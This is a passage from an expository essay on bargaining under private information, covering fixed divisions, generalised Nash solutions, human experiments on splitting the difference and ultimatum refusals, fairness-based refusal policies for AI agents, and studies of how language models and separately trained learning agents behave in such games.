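Cheating is also hard to catch in a single deal. A bid of 0.40 from a buyer with a value of 0.60 looks the same as an honest bid from a buyer with a value of 0.40. A marketplace operator with thousands of bids from one agent could detect the shading if it knew how values are distributed, because honest bids would spread evenly up to 1, while shaded bids never exceed 0.67.

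The fixed price removes the temptation to misstate limits, because each agent only accepts or rejects the price and neither can move it. Trade happens when the cost is below 1/2 and the value is above it, which is a quarter of all meetings. The average gain in those meetings is 1/2, so the average across all meetings is 1/8, or 75% of the available 1/6. A seller that names a take-it-or-leave-it price also realises 75%, but it keeps two thirds of the gains, whereas the fixed price divides them evenly.

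The fixed price is less flexible. If the buyer's value is 0.95 and the seller's cost is 0.55, the seller refuses 0.50 and a gain of 0.40 is lost. Strategic agents in the double auction would make that trade, but they would miss one with a value of 0.60 and a cost of 0.45, which would happen at the fixed price.

### Dividing by public facts

A fixed division does much better when both sides know that some deal is worth making. For example, if the seller's cost is always below 0.40 and the buyer's value is always above 0.60, both gain from trading at a price of 0.50. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (Van Damme and Lang, 2022) studies bargaining in which both players know what every agreement is worth to each of them, but each player's payoff without a deal is private. It shows that in a large class of cases where some deal is known to be worth making,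 only a fixed division is fully efficient.

In their example, two players must agree on how to award a dollar to one of them, possibly by lottery, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. No deal is less bad for a player who dislikes risk, because the 25 cents is certain and a lottery for the dollar is not. If the players knew each other's attitudes to risk, all the standard bargaining solutions would give the more risk-averse player a larger chance of winning. When these attitudes are private, but both players are known to prefer an even lottery to no deal, the only symmetric procedure that always produces agreement is to use the even lottery whatever their attitudes are.

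The reason is simple if the private payoffs are independent. When a deal is certain, a player's claim about its alternatives can only change its share, so every player would make whichever claim brings the largest share. More surprisingly, Van Damme and Lang find that the result also holds when the private payoffs are correlated, as long as all combinations of them are possible and one player's gain always reduces the other's payoff at the same rate. Negotiators are often advised to improve their alternative to a deal in order to get better terms. In these cases, a better alternative can improve the terms only if there is also some risk of no deal.

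The same result is a problem for anyone who wants to divide the true gains equally. Suppose two companies are dividing 100, and each privately knows whether it would get 10 or 30 without a deal. Suppose also that fairness requires every company to expect the same gain over its own alternative. A company whose alternative is 30 must then expect to end up with 20 more than a company whose alternative is 10. If a company whose alternative is 10 claims to have 30, it gets the same as a company that really has 30 when the talks succeed, and 20 less when they fail. The lie is therefore unprofitable only if talks always fail after a claim of 30. In that case companies that really have 30 gain nothing, and since everyone must expect the same gain, the other companies gain nothing either.

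Van Damme and Lang prove that the equal-gain rule leads to certain disagreement when payoffs are private and independent and the parties have no other money to redistribute. Their rule is strict because gains must be equal for every possible alternative, not just on average. An even split of the 100 is less equal but does far better. It leaves a company whose alternative is worth 10 better off by 40 and one whose alternative is worth 30 better off by 20, and neither has a reason to lie.

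Fearon's model of war has the same structure, because both states know that fighting is wasteful. State A would win a prize of 100 with probability 0.6. Fighting costs A 10 and costs B either 10 or 30, which only B knows. If the states divide the prize 60/40, matching the public odds, A gets 60 instead of the 50 it expects from war, and B gets 40 instead of 30 or 10. Both states therefore accept, whichever cost B has, and there is no war. This split works for any private costs, because war gives each side its expected share of the prize minus its cost of fighting.

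The 60/40 division is fair only in a limited sense, because it rewards strength and gives a B that dreads war three times as much gain from settling as A gets. An even split would look fairer but be less stable. At odds of 0.6 it gives A exactly its war value of 50, and at odds of 0.7 A would rather fight. The 60/40 division also depends on A accepting the odds as the standard, because A would expect 78 if it could make a final demand and gamble on B backing down.

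Suppose instead that both costs are known to be 10, but A's chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability, and only A knows which. The public odds are still 0.6. War is worth 70 to a strong A, so it refuses a share of 60 and fights. A weak A accepts, since war is worth only 30 to it. But B can infer from the acceptance that A is weak. War against a weak A is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to B, which is more than its share of 40, so B will want to back out of the agreement if it still can.

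A 70/30 split would barely work here. It gives a strong A its war value. Every A would accept it, so B learns nothing about A's strength from the agreement and still values war at 40 − 10 = 30. If each side lost only 5 by fighting, a strong A would need 75 and B would need 35, and no division of 100 could satisfy both.

The general condition is

W_A + W_B ≤ V,

where V is the value of the prize and W_A and W_B are the highest values that war has for any type of A and of B, given what that type knows. If the condition holds, some fixed division is acceptable to everyone. If it fails, and the two sides' private information is independent, no cleverer procedure can guarantee peace, because a weak state can always pass for a strong one.

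With public odds, W_A and W_B sum to the prize minus the lowest possible costs of fighting, so the condition always holds. It can fail when the odds are private, because both sides can have good reason to be optimistic at once. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, establish this contrast for every bargaining game in which states can reject a settlement and fight. They also show that an outside subsidy can restore peace. In the example with costs of 5, a third party could add 10 to the prize and pay A 75 and B 35.

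Their standard case of private resolve is the 1930s, when the British Foreign Office knew a fair amount about German arms but was unsure how far Hitler would go. With humans and AI systems, Goldstein worries about uncertainty over strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. If Goldstein is right, the split by public odds would be least reliable between humans and AI systems.

### Fair solutions for incomplete information

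Fixed divisions are crude, and game theorists have tried to extend the Nash solution to private information without ignoring that information. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, treat each possible version of a player, or type, as having its own stake in the agreement. Where the ordinary Nash solution maximises the product of two gains, theirs maximises a product with one factor for each type. If types are independent, it can be written as

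∏ G₁(t₁)^p(t₁) × ∏ G₂(t₂)^p(t₂),

where G₁(t₁) is the gain that type t₁ of the first player expects, p(t₁) is the probability of that type, and the second player's terms work the same way. Likely types count for more. The maximum is taken over payoffs that the players can reach in a certain kind of equilibrium of a bargaining game, so the solution doesn't assume that anyone will be honest against their own interest.

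Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, starts from three axioms instead. The first is that the solution should not depend on how probabilities and payoffs are scaled against each other. The second extends Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. The third is roughly that if random dictatorship, tossing a coin to decide who dictates the terms, would be efficient, then it is a fair solution.

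*Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) has a numerical example that makes the difference easier to see. A laptop maker and a chip supplier are dividing future profits. The maker knows whether its components will be old or new, and the supplier knows the same about its chip. Each thinks the other is equally likely to have old or new technology. Both facts become public before anyone is paid, so the contract can depend on them. The maker is indifferent to risk, and the supplier dislikes it (its utility is the square root of its income). The table gives the supplier's payment in millions of dollars, and the maker keeps the rest.

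| Components and chip | Profit | Nash in each case | Harsanyi and Selten | Myerson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old components, old chip | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old components, new chip | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New components, old chip | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| New components, new chip | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

If the parties apply the ordinary Nash solution once the facts are known, the supplier gets a third of the profit every time. A supplier with a new chip then faces an even chance of $4 million or $5 million, and it would be just as happy with a guaranteed $4.486 million. The maker doesn't mind risk, so it could pay that fixed amount instead and gain about $14,000 on average. So even when a division is fair in every case, both parties may want to change it while they are still uncertain.

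Both generalised solutions remove this risk, but they treat the supplier's types differently. Harsanyi and Selten's formula gives 4 million to either type. Myerson's solution gives each type a third of the profit expected with its chip, so the supplier with the better chip earns a million more. De Clippel and colleagues find some strategic support for Myerson's version. In their game, each side proposes a contract and then privately decides whether to insist on it. If neither insists, a coin toss picks one of the contracts. If only one insists, its contract probably takes effect, with some risk of no deal. If both insist, there is no deal. Under mild conditions, as the risk from one-sided insistence shrinks, the efficient outcomes of equilibria in which neither side insists approach Myerson's solution rather than Harsanyi and Selten's.

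The laptop case is favourable because nobody can lie about a fact that will soon be public, but a buyer's reservation price usually stays private permanently. Van Damme and Lang point out that in the dollar game with independent private attitudes to risk, both generalised solutions let the outcome depend on those attitudes, and so both include some chance of disagreement. A designer who programmed agents to follow either formula would be accepting that some bargaining will fail in return for a division that responds to each side's circumstances. Van Damme and Lang are not sure that this is the right choice, because players who see that they have missed a worthwhile deal will want to reopen the talks, and players who foresee this may reject the procedure from the start.

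### How people split what they cannot see

People do split the difference under private information, but usually between offers. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, collected complete sequences of offers from seven settings: 176 home sales in Colorado, 204 negotiations on a Spanish game show, 2,058 rickshaw fares in Jaipur, 21,734 wholesale used-car deals, 44,048 tariff negotiations from 1950–51, 74,356 injury claims against an insurer, and almost 7 million negotiations on eBay.

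For each offer from the third onwards, they measured how far the bargainer had moved from its own last offer towards the other side's. If a seller asks $200, the buyer offers $160 and the seller comes down to $180, the seller has moved half the distance. Offers clustered at this midpoint in every setting, but midpoint offers were a minority, from 4% of offers in the insurance claims to 19% in the rickshaw negotiations. On average, bargainers moved less than halfway in every setting except housing.

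Midpoint offers were also more likely to be accepted, by between 5.7 percentage points (rickshaws) and 21.9 points (insurance claims) after controlling for the round and the size of the concession. The difference was statistically significant in five settings, but not for rickshaws or housing. Slightly more generous offers were accepted less often than exact midpoints, which is hard to explain if bargainers care only about the price. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2024) add in the published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining*, that midpoint offers were less likely to make the other side walk away. Professional negotiators, such as used-car dealers and insurers, also split the difference.

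The midpoint of two offers generally doesn't split the surplus equally. If the seller's cost in the example is $100 and the buyer's value is $190, a price of $180 gives the seller $80 and the buyer $10. The seller could also have raised the midpoint to $185 by opening at $210. There seems to be some limit to how far extreme offers can shift the price, because sellers were less likely to propose the midpoint of the last two offers when the buyer's was extremely low.

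Keniston and colleagues suggest why bargainers might nonetheless regard the midpoint as fair. Judging by the refusals alone, a buyer who has refused $200 values the item at no more than $200, and a seller who has refused $160 has a cost of at least $160. The most they can still hope to share is therefore $40, and the midpoint, $180, divides it equally. This reasoning ignores what the size of each counteroffer reveals. Keniston and colleagues also prove that always splitting the last two offers can be an equilibrium among fully strategic players, but it is one of infinitely many, so self-interest alone doesn't predict the habit.

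It is harder to tell whether the convention prevents bargaining failure, because people who propose midpoints may differ in other ways from people who don't, and researchers cannot tell from the offers how much surplus was available. In the rickshaw study, some buyers made scripted offers, which is closer to an experiment, and midpoint offers were again estimated to increase acceptance.

Camerer, Nave and Smith (2018), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, ran a laboratory experiment in which they knew the surplus. In each round, two people had ten seconds to divide a sum between $1 and $6, but only one of them knew the amount. They bargained by moving offers on a screen, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The 110 subjects played 120 rounds each with changing partners. There was always money to share, so every round without a deal was a bargaining failure.

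If players in this game always split the sum evenly when they agree, some talks must fail to discourage lying. An informed player with $6 would get $3, but by pretending that the sum was $5 it could hand over $2.50 and keep $3.50. To make the lie unprofitable, talks must fail at least one time in seven when the sum is $5, because a 6/7 chance of $3.50 is worth $3. The same reasoning applies at each lower amount, so the predicted deal rate falls by 1/7 for each dollar less, down to 2/7 when the sum is $1. Another equilibrium has more agreement but less equal splits. The uninformed player gets $2 whenever the sum is $4 or more, and those talks never fail.

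| Sum to divide | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate if all splits are equal | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Deal rate in the alternative equilibrium | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Observed deal rate | 42% | 48% | 54% | 69% | 73% | 81% |
| Uninformed player's average share in deals | $0.63 | $1.05 | $1.44 | $1.77 | $1.93 | $2.13 |

Deals became more common as the sum grew, but less steeply than either equilibrium predicts. When the sum was $4 or less, 51% of deals were even splits. When it was $5 or $6, 31% of deals gave the uninformed player $2, a division that allows more agreement than an even split, and 19% split the money evenly. Overall, the subjects lost about a third of the money available.

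The ten-second limit probably caused some of these failures. More than half of the deals came in the last two seconds, and even $6 rounds failed 19% of the time, which neither equilibrium predicts. Software agents would have less trouble with the limit, but the informed player would still have a reason to understate the sum. A fixed payment of 50 cents to the uninformed player would have been acceptable to every informed player, so every round would have ended in a deal. But 50 cents is much less than the $1.49 that uninformed players averaged when they reached a deal, so they had good reason to hold out for more.

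## Refusing unfair offers

If uninformed players had always accepted 50 cents, informed players would have had no reason to offer more. The ultimatum game isolates the choice to accept or reject a poor offer, because the responder can only accept the proposer's division of a sum, called the pie, or leave both players with nothing. The two players meet only once.

If the pie is $10, a payoff-maximising responder accepts $1, so a proposer that expects this offers no more. Human responders often refuse such low offers. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an article in an online encyclopedia covering AI alignment, lists how often people in one experiment accepted each offer: 96% for $5, 79% for $4, 45% for $3, 27% for $2 and 20% for $1. A proposer who offers these people $5 keeps $4.80 on average, compared with $4.74 (0.79 × $6) for offering $4 and $1.80 for offering $1. Even a selfish proposer therefore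 does best by offering these people half.

This protection depends on how many people refuse low offers. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, compares American students with Kenyan farmers. Everyone in both groups accepted half of the pie, but only 2% of the farmers accepted a tenth of it, compared with 58% of the students. A selfish proposer should therefore offer the farmers much more than a tenth. If it offered the students a tenth, it would expect to get 0.58 × 90% = 52% of the pie, slightly more than from an even split.

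In a game played only once, refusing an offer of $1 costs the responder $1 and changes nothing else. A policy of refusing such offers can still benefit the responder if the proposer knows about it before making the offer. People get this benefit through reputation. A software agent might get it more directly, if its counterpart can read its code or run a copy of it. Arbital presents this as a dispute in decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an act by what it causes, so it should take the $1. Under logical decision theory, the agent also considers how its policy affects anyone who predicts it, so refusing can be the better choice.

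However, the same reasoning supports much bigger demands. If a payoff-maximising proposer can see that the responder refuses everything below $9, it offers $9. But a proposer can also commit itself, say to offering no more than $1, and if both agents commit in this way, they get nothing. A useful policy of refusal therefore needs a limit on what it is reasonable to demand, and a fair share is an obvious candidate.

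### Refusing just often enough

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a policy of refusing unfair offers in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two agents can read each other's code. Each gets 12 if they cooperate fully and 8 if they don't cooperate at all. The first agent's code shows that it will agree only to a deal that gives it 14 and the second agent 9. A payoff-maximiser in the second agent's position would accept, since 9 is more than 8. Yudkowsky argues that the second agent should refuse, because otherwise every agent that reads its code will offer it the same bad deal.

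Refusing every unfair offer hurts both agents when they honestly disagree about what is fair. If the other agent believes the fair outcome is 13 for itself and 11 for its partner, both refuse and get 8 each. Yudkowsky suggests accepting something in between, such as 10 for oneself and 11 for the other agent. Both then do better than 8, but the other agent gets less than the 12 it would get from an even split, so it gains nothing by asking for more. The principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up below its fair share.

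Arbital turns this principle into a rule for the ultimatum game. Let f be the share of the pie the responder thinks is fair for the proposer, and d the share the proposer demands. If d is larger than f, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below f/d. The proposer then expects slightly less than d × f/d = f, so demanding more than f does not help it. The table shows the limiting case of exactly f/d with f = 0.5.

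| Proposer's demand | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.51 | 98% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 2% |
| 0.60 | 83% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 17% |
| 0.80 | 62.5% | 0.50 | 0.125 | 37.5% |

The row for 0.51 shows the probabilistic rule's advantage over flat refusal. If one agent thinks the fair split is 51/49 and the other thinks it is 50/50, flat refusal destroys the whole surplus over a difference of one percentage point. Under the probabilistic rule, the expected loss is (d − f)/d, which approaches zero as the two standards converge but is still large when they differ widely.

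It is harder to choose how far below f/d the probability should be. Arbital suggests (f/d)^1.01. With a $10 pie, a proposer that demands $6 then expects $4.99, and one that demands $8 expects $4.98, compared with $5 for a fair offer. A penalty of a cent or two deters excessive demands only if almost everyone follows the rule. If 1% of responders accept everything, a selfish proposer does better by demanding $6 or $8 from everyone. Squaring f/d would deter every excessive demand as long as fewer than a third of responders accepted everything. But a proposer that sincerely thought $6 was its fair share would then be refused 31% of the time instead of 17%.

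Human responders refuse unfair offers more often than Arbital's rule requires. In the experiment above, they refused 55% of the $3 offers, while a responder following the rule would refuse 29%. Arbital suggests that the extra refusals may make sense in a population with some pushovers, because proposers will otherwise make low offers in the hope of meeting one.

The rule also works only if refusals are final. If a proposer can demand 0.6 five times and each attempt has an 83% chance of success, it almost always gets 0.6. To prevent this, the responder would have to decide once, at random, whether to walk away for good. Yudkowsky adds that the proposer's other opportunities matter, because refusing a buyer's unfair price does not punish the buyer if another seller will accept it.

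Some surplus is always lost when agents have different standards of fairness, and this may be unavoidable. According to Arbital, Stuart Armstrong proved that any bargaining solution that wastes nothing gives agents a reason to lie about their preferences. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, in which each agent gets what the other thinks is fair for it. In the example, the agent that favours an even split would get 11 instead of the 10 it gets under Yudkowsky's compromise, and the agent that wanted 13 would get 12 instead of 11.

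The weakness of Armstrong's rule is that an agent could lower its partner's payoff without lowering its own, out of spite or as a threat, because each agent's standard affects only the other's payoff. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent that shifts its standard in its own favour also lowers its own payoff. There is some dispute about whether fear of exploitation explains why capable agents would refuse deals at all, but if they do refuse, Yudkowsky's rule seems a better way to do it.

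### Fair sets and threats

In *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), Scott Garrabrant generalised the idea to any number of players. Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which that player does not feel exploited. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in every player's fair set.

This works only if the overlap contains at least one outcome, so Garrabrant restricts what can count as a fair set. Whatever the other players do, a player must have at least one reply that leaves it feeling unexploited. Any random mixture of such replies must also qualify, and the set of these replies must satisfy a continuity condition as the other players' behaviour changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one outcome that every player accepts. That outcome may still be bad, since the players may all feel unexploited when nobody cooperates.

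One of his examples shows how quickly small claims add up. Two players each choose a probability of cooperating, and cooperation costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. Full cooperation gives each of them 1. But each player thinks it deserves to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each allows the other at most 0.8, minus a tenth of whatever it falls short of 1.1 itself. If both get u, the best they can do is

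u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), so u ≈ 0.77.

Both wanted 10% more than an even split but end up with 23% less. That is still much better than flat refusal, which would leave them with zero.

A fair set protects only its owner, and Garrabrant notes that an agent may consider it fair to exploit others. If one player accepts as fair every outcome in which it cooperates, and the other objects only to getting less than its partner, the overlap includes outcomes in which the first player always cooperates and the second never does, and the procedure does not rule these out.

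Neither Yudkowsky nor Garrabrant defines the fair outcome, which Yudkowsky calls a magical solution and takes as given. The ROSE value, proposed in 2022, tries to define one without rewarding threats. Suppose two agents can create 10 by working together and would split it evenly. One of them then builds a device that can destroy 8 of the other's money without benefiting itself. The CoCo value, an established solution for players who can pay each other, treats the device as bargaining power and moves the split from 5/5 to 9/1 in the builder's favor. Under the ROSE value, the split stays at 5/5.

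The ROSE value does this by averaging what the players would get under different orders of who takes the initiative. A player can still demand compensation for giving up something that would have benefited it. If one agent would gain 10 from an action that makes the other lose 100, it can demand about 10 for not taking that action, but not 50 or 90.

The ROSE value can produce odd results. Suppose a baker will throw away a loaf unless a customer buys it. Withholding the loaf gains the baker nothing, so withholding it counts as a threat, and the customer pays almost nothing. To get more, the baker would have to agree on a price before baking. A player can also still gain from certain conditional threats, a game can have several ROSE outcomes for the players to argue over, and the theory does not yet cover games with private information.

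### When only the proposer knows the pie

To use the probability f/d, a responder must know how large the pie is. Suppose the pie is equally likely to be 10 or 20, only the proposer knows which, and both sides think an even split is fair. An offer of 5 is fair if the pie is 10 but too low if it is 20.

If the responder always accepts 5, a proposer with 20 can offer 5 and keep 15, instead of offering 10 and keeping 10. To remove that temptation, the responder must accept 5 with a probability a such that

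15a ≤ 10, so a ≤ 2/3.

The responder must therefore refuse a third of all offers of 5. If this works, every proposer with 20 offers 10, and only the honest proposers with a pie of 10 still offer 5. All the refusals fall on them, so they expect 3.33 instead of 5. When both sides could see the pie and agreed on what was fair, the deterrent destroyed nothing, because nobody made an offer that triggered it. With a hidden pie, some pies are lost to refusals even if everybody is fair. The average loss here is 1.67 out of an average pie of 15, or 11%.

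The responder may still want the policy. If small and large pies are equally likely, the responder expects ½ × 3.33 + ½ × 10 = 6.67 with it. If the responder always accepted 5, selfish proposers would always offer 5, and it would get 5. More generally, if the probability of a small pie is p, the responder expects 10 − 6.67p from the policy, which is more than 5 only if p is below three quarters. When small pies are more common than that, the responder does better by accepting every offer of 5, even though selfish proposers with 20 will then offer only 5.

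Applying the rule to the average pie fails to deter low offers and also penalizes honest proposers. If every proposer offers 5, the average pie is 15, the proposer's average fair share is 7.5 and its average demand is 10, so the responder accepts with probability 0.75. A proposer with 20 then expects 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 from the low offer, more than the 10 it gets by being fair, so it continues to make low offers. An honest proposer with 10 expects only 3.75 instead of its fair share of 5.

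A responder who knows that some proposers are dishonest still can't tell which ones to punish. Suppose half of the proposers have 10 and half have 20, and half of those with 20 pretend to have 10. Out of every four proposers, two honestly offer 5, one dishonestly offers 5 and one offers 10. Two out of every three refusals of 5 therefore punish an honest proposer. The responder can avoid this only by finding out the size of the pie.

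### Experiments with a hidden pie

People mostly seem to accept an offer when they can't tell whether it is fair. In an early experiment, published in 1993, Mitzkewitz and Nagel told only the proposer the size of the pie. In one version the proposer named the amount for the responder. In the other it named the amount it wanted to keep, so the responder didn't know how much was left. Subjects wrote out complete strategies in advance and played eight rounds against changing, anonymous opponents. Game theory predicts very similar outcomes in the two versions, but the subjects behaved significantly differently.

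Other experiments show proposers with a large pie acting as if it were small. In *Two-level ultimatum bargaining with incomplete information* (Guth, Huck and Ockenfels, 1996), one player made an offer to two others, who then divided it between themselves. Only the first player knew whether the pie was large or small. Most of those with the large pie offered two thirds of the small one, which is what a fair player with the small pie would have offered the two others.

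*Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* (Huang, Kessler and Niederle, 2023) provides the most complete comparison. A buyer's value was 70 or 90 and a seller's cost was 10 or 30, each with equal probability, so every pair could gain from trading. The buyer named a price, and the seller accepted or refused. The researchers varied whether each side also knew the other's value or cost. They ran 30 rounds with 374 subjects. Their analysis focuses on the last 10 rounds, when the players had experience, and the table covers only those rounds. The gap is the buyer's share of the gains from trade minus the seller's, counted as zero if the seller got more or refused.

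| Who knew the size of the pie | Gap (percentage points) | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.2 | 49.2% | 39.0% | 11.8% |
| Seller only | 20.1 | 53.8% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Buyer only | 20.6 | 54.9% | 34.5% | 10.6% |
| Neither | 25.0 | 54.2% | 31.9% | 13.9% |

When the seller could not see the buyer's value, the gap doubled but refusals hardly changed. Most of the difference came from buyers with a value of 90. They offered 6.8 units less when only they knew the size of the pie than when both sides did, and their offers looked like those of buyers with a value of 70. A price of 40 gives a seller with a cost of 10 an even split if the buyer's value is 70, but only 30 out of 80 if it is 90.

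Sellers gave buyers the benefit of the doubt rather than responding as in the worked example, by refusing enough low offers to make the disguise unprofitable. When Huang and colleagues paid sellers for accurate guesses of how many low offers came from buyers with low values, the sellers guessed too high. One possible reason is that a person who dislikes unfair treatment but wants the money finds it easier to accept an offer that might be fair.

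The sellers also seem to have cared about what the buyer intended. Sellers who couldn't see the buyer's value were 7.2 percentage points more likely to accept a given price if the buyer couldn't see their cost either. For sellers with a cost of 30, the difference was 14.2 points. A buyer who didn't know the cost was 30 may have thought the price was generous. Similarly, Arbital cites an experiment in which people accepted $2 out of $10 far more often when they knew the proposer was not allowed to offer more. The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot explain these differences because it depends only on the final payoffs, and Huang and colleagues found that it poorly predicted how behaviour changed with information.

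In these experiments, private information made fairness a weaker deterrent but did not make talks fail much more often. Sellers still refused 11% to 14% of offers, and each refusal lost the two sides a combined gain of at least 40. A fixed price of 50 would have given each side at least 20 in every round.

### Whether language models refuse

Language models respond differently to low offers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which proposes a framework for checking AI negotiators, summarises earlier work as showing that models tend to refuse low offers unless they are instructed to be purely rational maximisers, though this varies by model and prompt. But in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Gemma-7B, a small Google model, accepted almost any offer. The amount to be split ranged from 2 to 10, offers were whole numbers, and the model usually accepted even an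 offer of 1.

The same study estimates Gemma's α, the dislike of being behind, at 0.454, below the human range. Even that figure may be too high. With whole-number offers, the lowest positive offer from a pie of 3 is a third of it, so a model that accepts 1 might have accepted less. The model was much more generous as a proposer, offering between 46% and 48% on average in the versions that gave the players a gender. Such an agent is easy to exploit because it gives away nearly half when it proposes and accepts low offers when it responds.

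Examples in the prompt can considerably change a model's threshold, the lowest offer it will accept. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. They put six worked examples with reasoning in the prompt and varied how many showed a responder accepting. The model's threshold moved between roughly 10 and 40 tokens. Fan and colleagues treat acceptance as a sign of altruism, but a payoff-maximiser would also accept 10 tokens, so we can't tell from the threshold alone which motive the model is imitating.

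Agents agree easily when both are directly told to be fair. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told agents to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them divide $10 in 2,700 games. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Pairs of fair agents always agreed, nearly always on the first offer. Pairs of greedy agents agreed 93.7% of the time, and greedy proposers reached a deal with selfless responders 95% of the time.

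The high agreement rate among greedy agents is partly due to the rules, which allowed up to five rounds, so a responder could refuse four offers without losing any money. The fair pairs always agreed, but this was easier because both agents knew the pie was $10 and had the same standard of fairness. If the size of the pie had been hidden, a fair responder could not have checked whether an offer was half.

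A model's willingness to refuse may also depend on factors unrelated to the offer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activations. When they steered it towards sadness or disgust, it refused unfair offers more often, as people do. This is a problem for deterrence, because refusals deter a proposer only if it can predict them. A counterpart may also be able to lower the minimum offer an agent will accept by changing the tone of the conversation.

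People do not seem to mind if an agent refuses an offer on their behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged decisions in the ultimatum game and found a refusal by a language model acting for a person no less appropriate than a refusal by a human.

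## Agents with different standards of fairness

Probabilistic refusal causes many deals to fail when two agents' standards of fairness are far apart, and separate companies don't have to train their agents on the same standard. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They call it normative disagreement, a clash between agents that follow different but defensible principles for choosing among good outcomes.

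### Two fair answers to one game

Their simplest example is a version of a classic game in which two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert without talking to each other. Both know all the payoffs, and they get nothing unless they choose the same concert.

| Outcome | Bach fan | Stravinsky fan | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
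| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow a fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A utilitarian agent chooses Bach, which has the largest total payoff. An egalitarian agent chooses Stravinsky, which gives the worse-off player the most. The Nash rule, which maximizes the product of the players' average payoffs, selects a fair coin toss between the two that both players can see. If the chance of Bach is q, the average payoffs are 2 + 2q and 2 − q, and their product, 4 + 2q − 2q², is largest when q is one half. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the same coin toss, which gives each player 75% of the most it could get.

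If the Bach fan is utilitarian and the Stravinsky fan is egalitarian, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Each player's principle favours the concert it prefers, but the failure doesn't depend on self-interest, because they also get nothing if they swap principles. An egalitarian Bach fan goes to Stravinsky and a utilitarian Stravinsky fan goes to Bach, so they miss each other even though each was ready to accept its less preferred concert. The coin isn't a safe compromise either, because if one player follows it and the other always chooses Stravinsky, they meet half the time and get 1 each on average.

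Purely self-interested players would do poorly, but better than the utilitarian and the egalitarian, who get zero. In the equilibrium where self-interested players choose at random, each picks its favourite concert two thirds of the time. They meet in four cases out of nine, and the Bach fan gets 1.33 on average and the Stravinsky fan 0.67.

Fairness does rule out some demands. Suppose one outcome gives the players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11. The second player prefers the second outcome, but Stastny and colleagues point out that no impartial welfare function would choose it. An impartial function ranks outcomes the same way if the players swap places. If the two concerts were worth 3 and 2 to one player and 2 and 3 to the other, a shared coin toss would satisfy every impartial standard. But in asymmetric games like the one in the table, different respectable principles support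 different outcomes.

### Separately trained agents

Stastny and colleagues tested this with agents that learn by trial and error, in four environments:

- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate.
- In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. Any coin earns its collector 1, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Cooperation means leaving the other's coins alone.
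- The third environment repeats the concert game above.
- In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, two coins appear at a time. The players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can take a "disagreement coin", and it can do so alone.

The prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game have one obvious cooperative solution, while the other two games have several. In the bargaining Coin Game, for example, the players get the largest total by always collecting the cooperation coin, but under a standard that also includes equality, the less favoured player may sometimes take a disagreement coin.

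The researchers used two learning methods. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) accounts for how an agent's behaviour will change what the other agent learns next, and is not given a welfare function. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat starts from a welfare function chosen by the designer. It trains one policy to maximise this function and another to punish, and the agent switches to punishment when it detects that its partner has departed from the cooperative policy. Some tit-for-tat agents maximised the sum of the payoffs, and others maximised the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

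Each agent then played with the partner it had trained with (self-play) and with agents from other training runs (cross-play). Comparing results required a score that did not itself take sides between the standards. For each welfare function w in the experiment, Stastny and colleagues calculated

(w(result) − w(failure)) / (best possible w − w(failure))

and kept the highest value. If the standards in the concert game are the sum and the minimum, both Bach and Stravinsky score 1, the coin toss scores 0.9, and a mismatch scores 0. An outcome that is ideal by any one standard therefore counts as complete success, so a low score means real waste.

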